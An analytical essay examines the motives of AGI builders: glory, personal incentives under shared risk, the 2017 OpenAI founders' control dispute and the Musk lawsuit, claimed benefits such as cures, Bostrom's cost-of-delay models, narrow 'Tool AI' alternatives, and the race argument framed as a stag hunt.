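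Gao's list includes people who like being able to say that they contributed to something millions use. An academic might spend two years on a paper that a few dozen specialists read, while an engineer at OpenAI can improve ChatGPT and see relatives using it the same week. The attraction is partly being useful and partly being able to tell people about it. To separate the two, one could ask whether the engineer would be as pleased if nobody could ever learn of the contribution. Gao's wording, "being able to say", suggests that telling others matters to the people he had in mind.

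### Glory

In the discussion of Gao's list, one participant suggested that "glory" was a better name for the motive than "status and power". The participant defined it as working with the smartest and most competent people alive, on the hardest problems, to build a new general intelligence for the first time in human history, in exchange for money, prestige, fame and power. The critic who had first proposed "status and power" agreed.

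Glory includes the company of other talented people, which Duvenaud also named as a motive, and the sense of taking part in a historic event. A well-paid job in advertising can't provide that sense, however much colleagues admire the person doing it. Glory may also help explain how people can fear the technology and still want to build it. If advanced AI could end humanity, creating it is one of the most important things anyone has ever done, so the danger can make the work more attractive. Another participant made a similar point about meaning, saying that someone who races to build AGI safely and fails can see themselves as a tragic hero, while a policy advocate whose failure was obvious from the start would find much less meaning in the role.

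Glory is a very broad explanation, since a researcher who moves for money, better colleagues or a harder problem fits it equally well. It can be tested only where these motives conflict. If historic achievement matters most, researchers should leave a well-paying company that falls behind for one that leads, even at lower pay, and they should resist doing important work in secret. Tulloch has gone from Meta to OpenAI, to a startup, back to Meta and reportedly on to Anthropic. That fits wanting to work at the frontier, but Anthropic also reportedly pays the highest salaries in the industry.

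### Large rewards and a small share of the risk

*Making Sense of the Death Race*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), argues that personal rewards can draw engineers into work that endangers everyone. An engineer may believe that superintelligence will probably kill everyone but that their own choices hardly affect the probability, because OpenAI or Google will go ahead without them. If they take the job, they get a very large salary, interesting equipment and the respect of important people, and perhaps power and fame if humanity survives. Each engineer therefore has an incentive to join, even though together they bring about the disaster.

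For example, suppose a job at a frontier company pays an engineer $5 million more over five years than the alternative, and her taking it raises the chance of human extinction by one in a million. If she values her own and her family's survival at $1 billion, the added risk costs her one-millionth of that, or $1,000, so she will take the job if she thinks only of herself and her family.

If 10,000 engineers reason the same way and their effects add up, the chance of extinction rises by one percentage point. That costs each of them $10 million, twice what the job pays, so all of them would be better off if all had refused. Yet each engineer still gains by joining, whatever the others do. People outside the companies bear most of the risk and get none of the salaries. With eight billion people alive, the one-in-a-million chance of extinction that each engineer adds amounts to 8,000 deaths on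 average.

The conclusion does not depend much on the exact figures. If her pay and the value she places on survival stayed the same, the engineer would have to raise the risk by half a percentage point on her own before the job stopped being worth it to her. But the conclusion assumes that she cares very little about strangers. If she gave even modest weight to 8,000 expected deaths, $5 million would no longer seem like enough.

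If the argument is right, people caught in this position should support limits that bind every company but decline to resign alone. "Pacing the Frontier" is consistent with this, since it asked for government help and its signatories mostly stayed in their jobs. But people who stay because they think a careful developer is better than a careless one would behave the same way, so the petition is not evidence for one motive over the other. The argument also does not apply to the many researchers who think the risk is small.

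Yudkowsky and Soares themselves think this explanation is "somewhat overdoing things". They put more weight on engineers getting used to extreme risks, on founders' ordinary over-optimism, and on people not feeling the meaning of what they say. They also suspect that around 2015 some future leaders of AI companies found that calling AI a threat to the world could bring them funding and respect, which would make even the warnings partly a way of gaining status. Both are long-standing critics of the companies and are guessing at what other people were thinking, although they say they spoke to many of the founders beforehand.

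The claim to have almost no effect is much more believable from an ordinary engineer whom a company could replace within weeks than from the people who receive the largest offers. Meta may make such offers partly to harm a rival, but a company has little reason to offer anyone hundreds of millions of dollars unless it expects that person to change what it can build. If such a researcher raised the risk by one in a thousand instead of one in a million, the average toll in the example would be eight million deaths.

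## Power and control: the record of OpenAI's founders

The people who decide an AI company's ownership and board have more say over what it builds than any researcher they hire. In 2017 four of OpenAI's founders fought over those decisions, largely by email. They were Elon Musk, who already ran Tesla and SpaceX; Sam Altman, then head of the startup investor Y Combinator; the engineer Greg Brockman; and the researcher Ilya Sutskever. Musk did not get the control he wanted, left in 2018, and in 2024 sued the company, Altman and Brockman. The lawsuit made public the four founders' emails to each other and some of Brockman's private notes.

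OpenAI (2024) published many of the emails in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit* while defending itself in court. The company chose which emails to include, blacked out parts of them and wrote the commentary between them, so the emails deserve more trust than the commentary.

### Billions for computing

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit. Altman had pitched the idea to Musk that May as a "Manhattan Project for AI", according to a Reuters report in TechCentral, and one aim was to fend off rivals such as Google. Shortly before the launch, Altman proposed a rule requiring the board's consent to release any technology that might endanger humanity. Musk already doubted the structure and thought an ordinary company with a nonprofit beside it would probably work better.

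By the middle of 2017 the founders were worried about money. Sutskever reported in June that 95% of progress came from running big experiments quickly. University laboratories could once compete with Google because Google's extra machines only let it run more experiments side by side. Engineers had since learned to link hundreds of chips for a single experiment, and Sutskever estimated that the smallest competitive cluster had become 10 to 100 times larger. In July he wrote that less than $10 billion of hardware might be enough to build AGI. OpenAI then had 55 employees and relied on donations. Sutskever wrote that with enough funding they had "a real chance at setting the initial conditions under which AGI is born".

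Musk also wanted a change. After a meeting on 13 July, Brockman reported that he and Sutskever agreed with Musk that a nonprofit had been right early on but might not be any more. A week later Musk forwarded an article about China's AI plans as a further reason to change course. Brockman answered with a timetable: a nonprofit until the end of 2017, a for-profit company for AI research and hardware from 2018, and a government project at some unknown date. On 11 August, OpenAI's software beat the world's best players at a one-on-one version of the video game Dota 2. That night Musk called the win the "triggering event" for the next step.

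Nobody in these exchanges objected to making a profit. They fell out over who would be in charge.

### Musk's terms

Shivon Zilis, who acted as a go-between, told Brockman in early September that Musk wanted 50 to 60% of the shares and sounded "fairly non-negotiable" about it. According to OpenAI, Musk said on a call that he did not care about the equity personally but needed to accumulate $80 billion for a city on Mars.

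On 13 September Musk proposed a board on which he would appoint four directors and Altman, Brockman and Sutskever would hold three more seats, so that he "would unequivocally have initial control of the company". He expected this to change quickly as investors and independent directors joined, until the board had 12 members, or more likely 16 if it really ended up deciding the fate of the world. On a board of 16, his four seats would give him a quarter of the votes, which he called his minimum comfort level. He added that if everybody else they had invited onto the board was truly against the founders, "we should probably lose".

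Musk may well have intended to end up with only a large minority voice, but his terms did not oblige him to give up control. He proposed that a new director could join only if all but one of the existing directors agreed. With seven seats filled, any two directors could have blocked a new one, so Musk would have lost his majority only if at least three of his four appointees had voted to add another director. Two days later, his wealth manager registered Open Artificial Intelligence Technologies, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, as the proposed new home for the work.

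### The email of 20 September

OpenAI says the others came close to accepting. Instead, on 20 September, Sutskever and Brockman sent Musk and Altman an email titled "Honest Thoughts". They wrote that they had kept quiet about several concerns because they feared harming the relationship and losing Musk's and Altman's good opinion.

They told Musk that his structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". He had said he did not want this, but the negotiation had convinced them that absolute control was extremely important to him. As an example, they recalled that he insisted on being chief executive so that everyone would know who was in charge, even though he hated the job. The title gives little extra power to someone who already controls the board, so this demand looks more like a wish for status, though a company may also run better if everyone knows who makes the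 decisions.

Musk had apparently reassured them that their greatest power was being able to leave at any time. They disagreed, because the company would matter much more than any individual once it was really on track to AGI. If Musk no longer needed them by then, threatening to resign would not restrain him.

OpenAI's goal, they wrote, was "to make the future good and to avoid an AGI dictatorship". Musk feared that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's DeepMind, could create one, and they shared that fear. They therefore argued that it would be a bad idea to build a company in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose to, especially when they could design one in which nobody could. They objected to anyone having that option, so their argument applied even if Musk was a good man who didn't want to be a dictator.

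In the shorter part addressed to Altman, Sutskever and Brockman praised his judgement but said they had not been able to trust it fully, because they did not understand his "cost function", an engineer's term for the quantity a system tries to minimise. They meant that they could not tell what he wanted. He too wanted to be chief executive, and the reasons he gave had changed. They asked him, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?" and how it connected to his political goals.

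The question shows that two close colleagues could not work out Altman's motives after almost two years of working with him, though it is not evidence that those motives were bad. Outsiders should therefore be even less confident in their own guesses. When asked in Stratechery's 2025 *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman* for his personal reason for starting OpenAI, Altman began with a belief about building AGI that he said he had held all along.

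Brockman and Sutskever also admitted that they had let the prospect of a financial return in two or three years drive their decisions, and that this was why they had not pressed the issue of control. They had thought their equity was good enough, "so why worry?" The confession may have been partly tactical, since admitting a fault can win trust, but it did embarrass them. It also suggests how money can influence people who believe in a mission. Their shares made it easier to put off an awkward question about who would control the technology, though they do not describe trading the mission for shares.

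Musk replied nine minutes later that he had had enough. He told them they could either leave and do something on their own or continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit. He would stop funding it until they firmly committed to stay, because otherwise he would be a fool providing "free funding for you to create a startup". Altman wrote that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure.

In January 2018 Musk wrote that OpenAI was on "a path of certain failure relative to Google", and that the only way out he could see was a major expansion of OpenAI, of Tesla's AI work, or both. OpenAI says he proposed merging OpenAI into Tesla. He resigned as co-chair in February. That December he put OpenAI's chance of being relevant compared with Google at 0% unless it changed dramatically, and said it needed billions of dollars a year. In March 2019 OpenAI set up a capped-profit company under the nonprofit.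 Musk founded a competitor, xAI, in 2023.

### Brockman's diary

Brockman kept a diary during the negotiations. In 2017 he wrote, "This is the only chance we have to get out from Elon," and asked himself whether Musk was the "glorious leader" he would pick. He also asked, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" He wrote that accepting Musk's terms would destroy both "our ability to choose" and "the economics". According to TechCentral, Musk's lawyers used the question about $1 billion to argue that profit motivated OpenAI's leaders more than the mission did.

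The diary is good evidence that Brockman wanted to be very rich, since he had nobody to impress in it. AP's *Federal court rejects Elon Musk's claims against OpenAI* (2026) reported that he disclosed at the trial that his stake in OpenAI was worth about $30 billion. But the diary line does not show that he would have stopped working on AGI if the answer to his question had been "nothing here will". He was choosing between ways of building AGI, and he compared them on money and on the ability to choose, which meant not having a boss he couldn't overrule.

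The diary and the September email also differ on the finances. According to the diary, Musk's terms ruined the economics, but the email describes the equity as having seemed good enough to stop the two men worrying. The terms may have changed in between, or Brockman may have changed his mind about them.

In January 2018 Brockman wrote to Musk about OpenAI's purpose in a very different tone. He said that they should try their best to remain a nonprofit because their duty should be to humanity, that they should put more effort into safety, and that "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies." He also called the moral high ground "our biggest tool". He could have sincerely held this principle while noticing that it was useful for winning the trust of governments and other researchers. He was also writing to a donor who had threatened to stop funding OpenAI if it turned into a startup. The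 diary and the letter may both be sincere, since Brockman could have wanted both a billion dollars and a good future for humanity.

### The lawsuit and its outcome

Musk argued that he had given about $38 million to a charity and that its leaders had turned it into a business to enrich themselves. He asked the court to remove Altman and Brockman from leadership, undo OpenAI's 2025 restructuring, and make OpenAI and its investor Microsoft give up as much as $134 billion. The money would have gone to OpenAI's charitable arm, not to him (Lyn, 2026, *Elon Musk loses lawsuit against Altman, OpenAI over nonprofit claims*). OpenAI answered that it had never promised to remain a nonprofit forever, that Musk had known this, and that he was suing because he had failed to get control of it and now owned a rival.

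The emails support part of each side's story. Musk can hardly have objected to profit on principle in 2017, since he registered a for-profit company that September. But on 20 September he told the others that he would not pay for a startup, which is close to the complaint he brought seven years later. Altman replied that day in favour of the nonprofit, and Brockman also wrote in favour of it in January 2018. They created the for-profit arm 14 months after Brockman's letter. In a message to Musk drafted in 2022, OpenAI's side said it had seen no alternative, given the capital it needed, and that its board could cancel all the equity if safety required it.

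On 18 May 2026, after a three-week trial in Oakland, California, a nine-person jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. The jury was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its finding and dismissed the claims. International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) explains that the jurors thought any harm to Musk had happened before the cut-off dates, which ranged from August 2021 to August 2022 depending on the claim. Musk said he would appeal.

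The jurors never decided whether anyone had betrayed the charity, as Gulf News' *Statute of limitations* (2026) points out, and no court ruled on anybody's motives. Both sides have talked as if one had, making claims the verdict doesn't support. OpenAI's lawyer said the jury had found the lawsuit to be an "after-the-fact contrivance", and Musk said Altman and Brockman had undoubtedly enriched themselves by stealing a charity and the only question was when.

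### Altman's "ring of power"

Altman gave his own account of the conflicts on his blog on 10 April 2026. He wrote that he was proud of having refused Musk the "unilateral control he wanted over OpenAI", according to TheWrap's *Sam Altman Responds to 'Incendiary' New Yorker Article and Molotov Cocktail Attack*, though he also admitted to many mistakes. Someone had thrown a Molotov cocktail at his house the night before, a few days after the New Yorker published a long investigation headlined "Sam Altman May Control Our Future—Can He Be Trusted?" With the trial also less than three weeks away, he had good reason to present himself as the man who had kept power from the wrong people.

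Sam Altman was trying to explain why there had been so much "Shakespearean drama" between AI companies. "Once you see AGI you can't unsee it," he wrote, and it has a "ring of power" dynamic that "makes people do crazy things". The ring in *The Lord of the Rings* lets its wearer dominate others and corrupts most of those who touch it. According to PC Gamer's *It has a real 'ring of power' dynamic to it*, Altman said the ring was "the totalizing philosophy of 'being the one to control AGI'", not AGI itself.

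The comparison is apt because some of Tolkien's characters refuse the ring for fear that they would try to use it for good. Sutskever and Brockman made a similar point in 2017, when they warned that Musk might keep absolute control "despite current intent to the contrary". Altman was describing a temptation that affects people with good intentions, and he did not clearly exempt himself.

His remedy was to share the technology widely so that nobody has the ring. The Decoder's *Someone threw a Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home* quotes him proposing two ways to do this, individual empowerment and "making sure democratic system stays in control". He wrote that OpenAI wanted to be "a voice and a stakeholder" without having all the power.

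Individual empowerment would do less than it seems to. Anyone with a ChatGPT account can use OpenAI's models, but the company still decides what those models will refuse to do, when to train a stronger one and who gets it first. Giving a billion people access spreads the technology's benefits without giving them any say in these decisions, so the remedy depends mostly on democratic control.

PC Gamer criticised Altman on this point, asking why an unelected executive should be a stakeholder at all if the goal was to democratise the technology. Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts*, by a columnist who disclosed that his fiancé works at Anthropic, agreed with much of his post but argued that OpenAI had fought legislatures whenever they tried to regulate AI. The company had lobbied against a California bill to set safety standards for frontier companies and for a weaker AI Act in the European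 Union. It had also backed an Illinois bill that would shield it from liability for serious harm if it published safety reports and had not caused the harm recklessly or intentionally.

Lobbying is part of the democratic process, as Platformer partly concedes, and a company can oppose a bill because the bill is bad. Any large firm would also like less liability, so the Illinois case may have more to do with money than power. But Altman had said that the democratic process must remain more powerful than companies, and OpenAI was using its resources to limit that process's power over it.

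Other critics had applied the ring metaphor to Altman before he wrote the post. *OpenAI #13*, a commentary from 2025, listed eight ways the ring might have corrupted him. A reader added OpenAI's use of non-disparagement clauses, which it could enforce by withholding equity it had already paid to staff. The reader thought the clauses were worse than outmanoeuvring Musk or the board, which could be seen as fair play among rivals, because they were a way of controlling the people Altman worked with.

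On 30 November 2026, Altman and Brockman wrote in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that human control was a reason both to keep building AI and to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They added that commercial competition helps prevent a concentration of power. They would give better evidence of their motives if they supported a specific limit that made OpenAI lose its lead.

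### Three motives that look alike

A founder who demands a large share of the votes may want power for its own sake, to keep it from a rival, or to steer the technology towards a good result. The demand is consistent with all three motives, but they differ in what the founder would settle for. Someone who wants power for its own sake will refuse an arrangement in which nobody rules, however safe it is. Someone who mainly fears a rival should be content if a trustworthy third party builds the technology first, or if nobody does. Someone who wants to steer the technology needs a say but can accept being outvoted, and can hand the job to others who would steer it the same way.

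Musk's letters contain evidence of all three motives. He wrote anxiously about DeepMind from early 2016, which fits fear of a rival. The 25% he called his minimum, and his remark that the founders should lose if everyone was against them, fit a wish to steer. His insistence on a majority of the shares, initial control of the board and the top job fits a wish for power. If Musk had mainly feared Google, he should still have wanted to back an OpenAI run by other people he trusted, but he ended the talks when they questioned his control. However, by January he also thought OpenAI was bound to fail, which gave him another reason to withdraw, and he kept giving it some money after he left the board.

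The most damaging story about Musk comes from Altman, who testified that Musk once suggested control of OpenAI could pass to his children when he died. If true, the suggestion would be hard to explain as fear of Google. But Altman was testifying years later, in a trial in which Musk was trying to have him removed.

Sutskever and Brockman told Musk that they would give up equity and personal control and make themselves easy to fire if that would let them work with him. People who wanted power for themselves would be unlikely to offer this, even as flattery, because Musk might have accepted. Their email best fits a wish to keep any one person, whether Hassabis or Musk, from controlling AGI. Sutskever's July plan fits a wish to steer AGI, but it also called for "an overwhelming hardware advantage", and whoever can set the initial conditions for AGI has enormous power, whatever they intend. Brockman's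 diary is mostly about money and independence, and he could want to escape another man's control without wanting to control others.

Altman's motives are the hardest to judge from the record. He would have refused Musk's terms if he feared a dictatorship, but also if he wanted the top job himself, as he evidently did. His later conduct is more informative. At the trial, AP reported, he testified that the founders had started OpenAI partly because they thought no single person, however well-meaning, could be allowed to control AGI. By that standard, whether anyone can remove him matters more than his intentions. OpenAI's board tried to remove him in November 2023, but he had his job back within days. He may have believed, perhaps rightly, that the board was making a terrible mistake, but anyone who holds on to power can believe that, even someone who took it only to keep it from a rival.

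### Founders and employees

Almost no one who does capabilities work has been in this position. The four men were negotiating over board seats and majority stakes, while an engineer who joins OpenAI today negotiates over salary, shares and perhaps which team to work on. Founders are also unusual to begin with, because someone who starts a company to build AGI usually thinks that they in particular should influence how it turns out, whereas an employee can take a job there without believing this.

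The published emails contain little about the other 50 or so people at OpenAI in 2017 beyond Sutskever's wish to increase their number. Brockman mentioned in January 2018 that the company was losing people "pretty much only" over pay. OpenAI also says that its team did not want to work at Tesla, but gives no reasons. Some employees care about influence, like those who doubted they would have as much at Meta. Usually they want to help decide which experiments get chips, or to shape a model's behavior before the company releases it, rather than to control AGI themselves.

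## Benefit to humanity as a reason to build

The leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all say they want AGI for the good it could do. If this reason held up, it would be the strongest justification for the work.

### Cures, knowledge and abundance

When Demis Hassabis pitched DeepMind to investors in 2010, his business plan was to solve intelligence and then use it to solve everything else. In a talk at Stanford (McDowell, 2026), he recalled that the plan confused people but that he meant it, and that "everything else" meant above all science and medicine. In *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026), he puts curing disease first among the benefits he hopes for, especially diseases that mostly affect poorer countries, followed by energy, climate and the environment. He also says that nothing is more thrilling than discovering something for the first time.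 At Stanford he added that he would have found a way to work on AI in a university if DeepMind had failed. So he probably did not need the prospect of a fortune, but this remark is as consistent with a fascination with intelligence as with a wish to cure disease.

Dario Amodei's reason is more personal. Big Technology's *The Making of Dario Amodei* (2025) recounts that his father, Riccardo, died of a rare illness in 2006, when Amodei was in his early twenties. Within four years, a breakthrough turned an illness that killed half its patients into one that doctors could cure 95% of the time. Amodei said he got really angry when people called him a "doomer" who wanted to slow things down, because his father had died for lack of a cure that could have come a few years earlier. He told the same story in an interview that Fortune (2025) reported, and said it had taught him "the urgency of solving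 the relevant problems".

In 2025 the story was also useful to Amodei, because Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was accusing him of wanting to keep AI for his own company. But Amodei's career fits the story. After his father's death he switched from theoretical physics to biology, and he later studied proteins in and around tumours to detect spreading cancer. He came to think that biology was too complex for people to understand without thousands of researchers, and that only AI could fill the gap. He joined his first AI company, Baidu, in November 2014. The switch to biology is the best evidence, because he made it years before anyone could make a fortune from AI, though it can't show why he stays at Anthropic now.

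Amodei wrote in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that he concentrates on the risks of AI partly because he sees them as the only obstacle to a "fundamentally positive future". Asimov Press' *Levers for Biological Progress* quotes his prediction that AI will compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10.

When Stratechery asked Altman for his personal reason, he said that AGI, if people could make it a net force for good, would be "one of the most exciting, interesting, impactful, positive things anybody could ever do". He then called it the most "interesting and amazing cool thing to work on". His answer mixes benefit, curiosity and historic importance, and he may not separate them himself. The good he has in mind is plentiful, cheap intelligence. He compared AGI to the transistor, which became cheap and spread into everything. Hassabis speaks of "radical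 abundance", an economy no longer built around scarcity, but he admits that nobody has worked out how everyone would share in it.

### The cost of delay

If AI will cure most diseases, then delaying it means that some people will die whom it could have saved. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen gave a crude version of this argument in a 2023 manifesto, which called preventable deaths caused by slowing AI down "a form of murder". Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who asked Hinton why he was doing the research, works through the numbers in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). The paper likens superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal, and rejects the common comparison with Russian roulette.

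His simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, their yearly chance of dying would be about 0.07%, and they could expect to live another 1,400 years. Let x be the probability that the launch kills everyone. Launching raises life expectancy if (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, that is, if x is below about 97%. If superintelligence extended the remaining 40 years only to 60, the limit would drop to 33%.

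A company or government more often has to decide whether to go somewhat slower, and then the numbers are very different. Suppose that superintelligence launched today would have a 10% chance of killing everyone and would otherwise end all deaths at once, and that only the eight billion people now alive count. Launching today would leave 7.2 billion survivors on average. According to Bostrom, 170,000 people die every day, or about 62 million a year, so 7.938 billion would still be alive after a year's wait. Launching then would leave the same average number of survivors if the risk had fallen to 9.3%. If a year of safety work reduced the risk to 9%, waiting would save about 24 million lives on average, but if it reduced the risk only to 9.5%, waiting would lose about 16 million.

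For people who count only the living, the answer depends mainly on how much safer a year of work would make the launch, which nobody knows how to measure. The example also makes two assumptions that favour haste. If superintelligence would prevent only a tenth of deaths, waiting would be worthwhile as long as the risk fell below 9.93%. If 800 billion people who might live in future centuries also counted, the risk would only have to fall below 9.993%. Whether future people count therefore matters more than anything else in the example, because if they do, almost any gain in safety is worth a year's delay.

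Bostrom's more elaborate models include safety progress. In these, it is usually best to launch at once when the risk is low and to wait a few years at most when it is higher. Very fast safety progress favours an early launch because a short wait is enough, and so does very slow progress, because a long wait achieves little. He expects safety research to go fastest once researchers can study the finished system, so for many settings of the model, the best plan is to reach AGI quickly and then pause briefly before deploying it fully.

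These models probably exaggerate the harm of a short delay. In them, everyone has a constant 1-in-40 chance of dying each year, which follows from a 40-year life expectancy if the risk doesn't rise with age. But 62 million of the world's eight billion people die each year, which is less than 1 in 100, so about a third as many people would die during a one-year delay as the models imply.

The mathematician Olle Häggström raises broader objections in *Full speed ahead!* He complains that Bostrom ignores future generations, although Bostrom's earlier work helped make their interests central to the debate about extinction. He also objects that Bostrom never mentions consent, and thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence. Bostrom does say in his paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, that he considers only existing people and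 leaves the rest for later work. In an online discussion of the paper, a reply that appears to be his adds that he would not endorse this view all things considered, but that it may be one part of a more plausible one. If so, the calculation shows that delay leads to deaths and must make AI safer to be justified, but not that anyone should hurry.

Bostrom points out that people who are old, sick or poor gain the most from an early launch. A healthy, well-paid engineer of 30 can wait ten years at little personal risk, so if she hurries because of the harm done by delay, she is probably thinking of other people. She might still accept more danger than humanity should. *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* finds that a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish people who value their own survival should be willing to gamble more.

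### Could narrower systems do the same good?

Bostrom's choice between launching and waiting assumes that the cures depend on superintelligence, but Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit focused on technological risks, thinks most of them do not. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) defines AGI as a combination of high autonomy, generality and intelligence, and argues that the danger comes from having all three together. He wants governments to prevent this combination, partly by capping the computing power used to train and run AI. Companies would instead build "Tool AI", which can be extremely capable as long as it lacks at least one of the three and people can control it. If this worked, most of the deaths in Bostrom's calculation would no longer be a reason to build superintelligence, because people could have the cures without its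 risks.

The best example is AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind system for which Hassabis shared a Nobel Prize. It predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape in seconds, while laboratories used to take years to work out a single one. Hassabis says that three million researchers in 190 countries use it. AlphaFold doesn't raise fears of an AI takeover, because it can only predict the structures of molecules.

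But AlphaFold was unusually well suited to AI. Hassabis told Manyika that he looks for problems with a huge number of possible answers, enough data or a good enough simulator to learn from, and a clear quantity to maximise or minimise. Protein folding had all of these, including about 150,000 structures that biologists had worked out over decades. Much of medicine lacks them. A researcher who wants to know what starts Alzheimer's disease, for example, has no database of correct answers and no score to improve.

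The builders' strongest reply to the case for narrow tools is that a tool for one task cannot replace the thousands of researchers Amodei thought biology needed. He wants AI to do the work of all of them. *The Adolescence of Technology* accordingly defines "powerful AI" as a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and can work in every way a person can through a computer.

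The reply is a better argument for generality than for autonomy. A very intelligent, general system that suggested experiments and waited for scientists to approve them could still be a tool in Aguirre's sense. It would be slower than a system that ran the whole laboratory, and the number of lives lost to the restriction would depend on the length of the delay. That delay might be small where steps other than thinking take up most of the time. Bostrom notes, in discussing systems just short of AGI, that new treatments need long clinical trials and then more time to reach patients around the world.

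Hassabis would have preferred something close to Aguirre's plan. He said at Stanford that, ideally, scientists would have built AGI in a research facility like CERN, the physics laboratory, testing each step carefully. AGI might have arrived ten years later, but specialised systems like AlphaFold would have been curing diseases in the meantime. He said chatbots changed this by turning general models into a commercial product that companies could improve with engineering and money. So Hassabis does not regard the present race as the best way to get the benefits, and he presumably stays in it more because of what others would build without him.

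### AI as humanity's successor

Bostrom, Aguirre and most of the builders agree that human extinction would be a terrible loss. A few prominent people in the field are less sure. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning and a former senior scientist at Google DeepMind, asked in a 2015 talk whether it would be so bad if humans were not the final form of intelligent life. In 2023 he said that AI could displace us from existence and that "we should not resist succession". Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, has reportedly called superintelligent AI the next step in evolution and dismissed efforts to protect human consciousness from it as "speciesist", meaning prejudiced in favour of one's own species.

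Someone with this opinion might not count the catastrophe in the cost-of-delay calculation as a loss, and would then have nothing to weigh against speed. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, takes the opposite view. Aguirre lists him with Hinton among the scientists who have warned that smarter-than-human AI could cause human extinction, which they want to prevent.

The accusation of prejudice has some force if the successors would be conscious, happy and wiser than we are. But an AI that killed everyone while pursuing a badly chosen goal might have no experiences and never create anything worthwhile. Anyone who wants worthy successors would therefore need to control what AI systems value, which is also much of what people need to do to survive alongside them. Even if the successors were admirable, Häggström's objection about consent would still apply, because eight billion people have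 not agreed to be replaced. The view that replacing humanity would be acceptable seems to be rare, and Gao's list doesn't include it.

### When benefit and advantage conflict

One way to test whether someone really builds AI for its benefits is to look at cases where providing them meant giving something up, as with AlphaFold. DeepMind released the predicted structures of 200 million proteins for free, although Hassabis thinks they would have been hugely valuable if the company had kept them. He told the Stanford audience that one organisation could have explored only a small part of their uses, and that AlphaFold had learned from public data. The decision supports his account of his motives, though a company as rich as Google could afford it, and it must have improved DeepMind's reputation among scientists.

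DeepMind's sister company Isomorphic Labs, which Hassabis also runs, is a business trying to turn this kind of research into medicines. Hassabis hopes that profits from drugs for richer countries will let it cure other diseases without needing a return. Fortune (2026) reported in February that the company hoped to begin clinical trials of its cancer drugs by the end of the year. If it later spends heavily on patients who cannot pay, that will be much better evidence than the plan. Hassabis seems to recognise that promises are not enough, since he told the Stanford audience that the industry had to stop talking about curing cancer and "actually cure cancer".

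More often, the same choice benefits both the public and the company, so it reveals little about the company's motives. Amodei told Big Technology that improving a model from undergraduate to graduate level in biochemistry would matter to a drug company like Pfizer. That improvement could both help patients and bring in revenue. Altman said in 2025 that OpenAI would put GPT-5 in the free version of ChatGPT, which would spread the benefits widely. But he had changed his mind about the free version after the Chinese company DeepSeek won a large audience by giving away a leading model. In the same interview, he said that a site with a billion daily users would be worth more in five years than the best model.

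Häggström suspects that glory and ambition drive Amodei more than money does, but his main evidence, the heroic tone of an essay's last paragraph, is thin. How Anthropic divides its chips would be better evidence. If it regularly gave them to research on neglected diseases when paying customers wanted them for writing software, neither profit nor the wish to lead would explain the choice very well.

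Engineers face a simpler version of this choice. Someone who joined a frontier company mainly to cure diseases could probably find a job applying existing models to medicine, for less money and with less influence over the next model. Staying would fit her motive if she believed only a more powerful system could find the cures, but it would be harder to explain if she thought today's models were good enough.

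## The argument that someone else would build it anyway

Hassabis may be staying in a race he would not have chosen because others would run it without him, and many others reason the same way. Marks named fear of less responsible competitors as one reason AI companies keep building, and Coxon attributed the same fear to Anthropic's staff. Amodei (2026) applied the argument to states in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing that not building AI would deprive humanity of its benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian powers.

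### Four premises

Written out in full, the argument is:

1. Somebody will build superintelligence whatever I do.
2. If I hold back, it will arrive at almost the same time.
3. It will turn out better if I help to build it than if the people who would take my place do.
4. My joining will not make everyone else go much faster.

Therefore I should build it, even though it is dangerous.

The "I" in the argument can be an engineer, a company or a country, and a premise that is true of one may be false of another. Premises 2 and 4 sound alike, but premise 2 is about my own contribution and premise 4 is about how rivals react to it.

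The argument appeals to people who are afraid of AI because it doesn't require AI to be safe. Someone who thinks their own company has a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe can accept it if they think the next company's chance is higher. But premise 3 requires me to make a difference, which conflicts with premises 2 and 4 unless I can change how superintelligence turns out without changing when it arrives. A safety researcher might manage that, but it is much harder for someone whose job is to make training faster.

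### Two developers

Whether a developer should race also depends on what its rivals would do if it held back. Joe Carlsmith, writing for himself while employed at Anthropic, gives an example with two rival countries that also applies to two companies. Suppose each side believes there is a 50% chance of extinction if it alone rushes to build superintelligence, a 60% chance if only its rival rushes, and a 10% chance if neither does.

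To turn this into a payoff table, we assume that each developer values survival at 100 if it wins, 60 if its rival wins and 80 if neither dominates, and values extinction at 0. We also assume that if both rush, each is equally likely to win, and the risk of extinction depends on which one does. Each cell lists the expected value to A, then to B.

| | B holds back | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 72, 72 | 24, 50 |
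| **A rushes** | 50, 24 | 37, 37 |

If B rushes, A does better by rushing too, getting 37 instead of 24. This is the race argument. But if B holds back, A does better by holding back too, getting 72 instead of 50, because rushing would add 40 percentage points to the risk of extinction. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag only by working together, but who will each go after a hare if they expect the other to leave. Axios compared the AI race to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by rushing whatever the other does, so both rush unless something outside the game stops them.

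In a stag hunt, each side's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. With these numbers, A should hold back if it thinks B is more than about 37% likely to hold back. Carlsmith warns that developers who assume their rivals will race can make that assumption come true.

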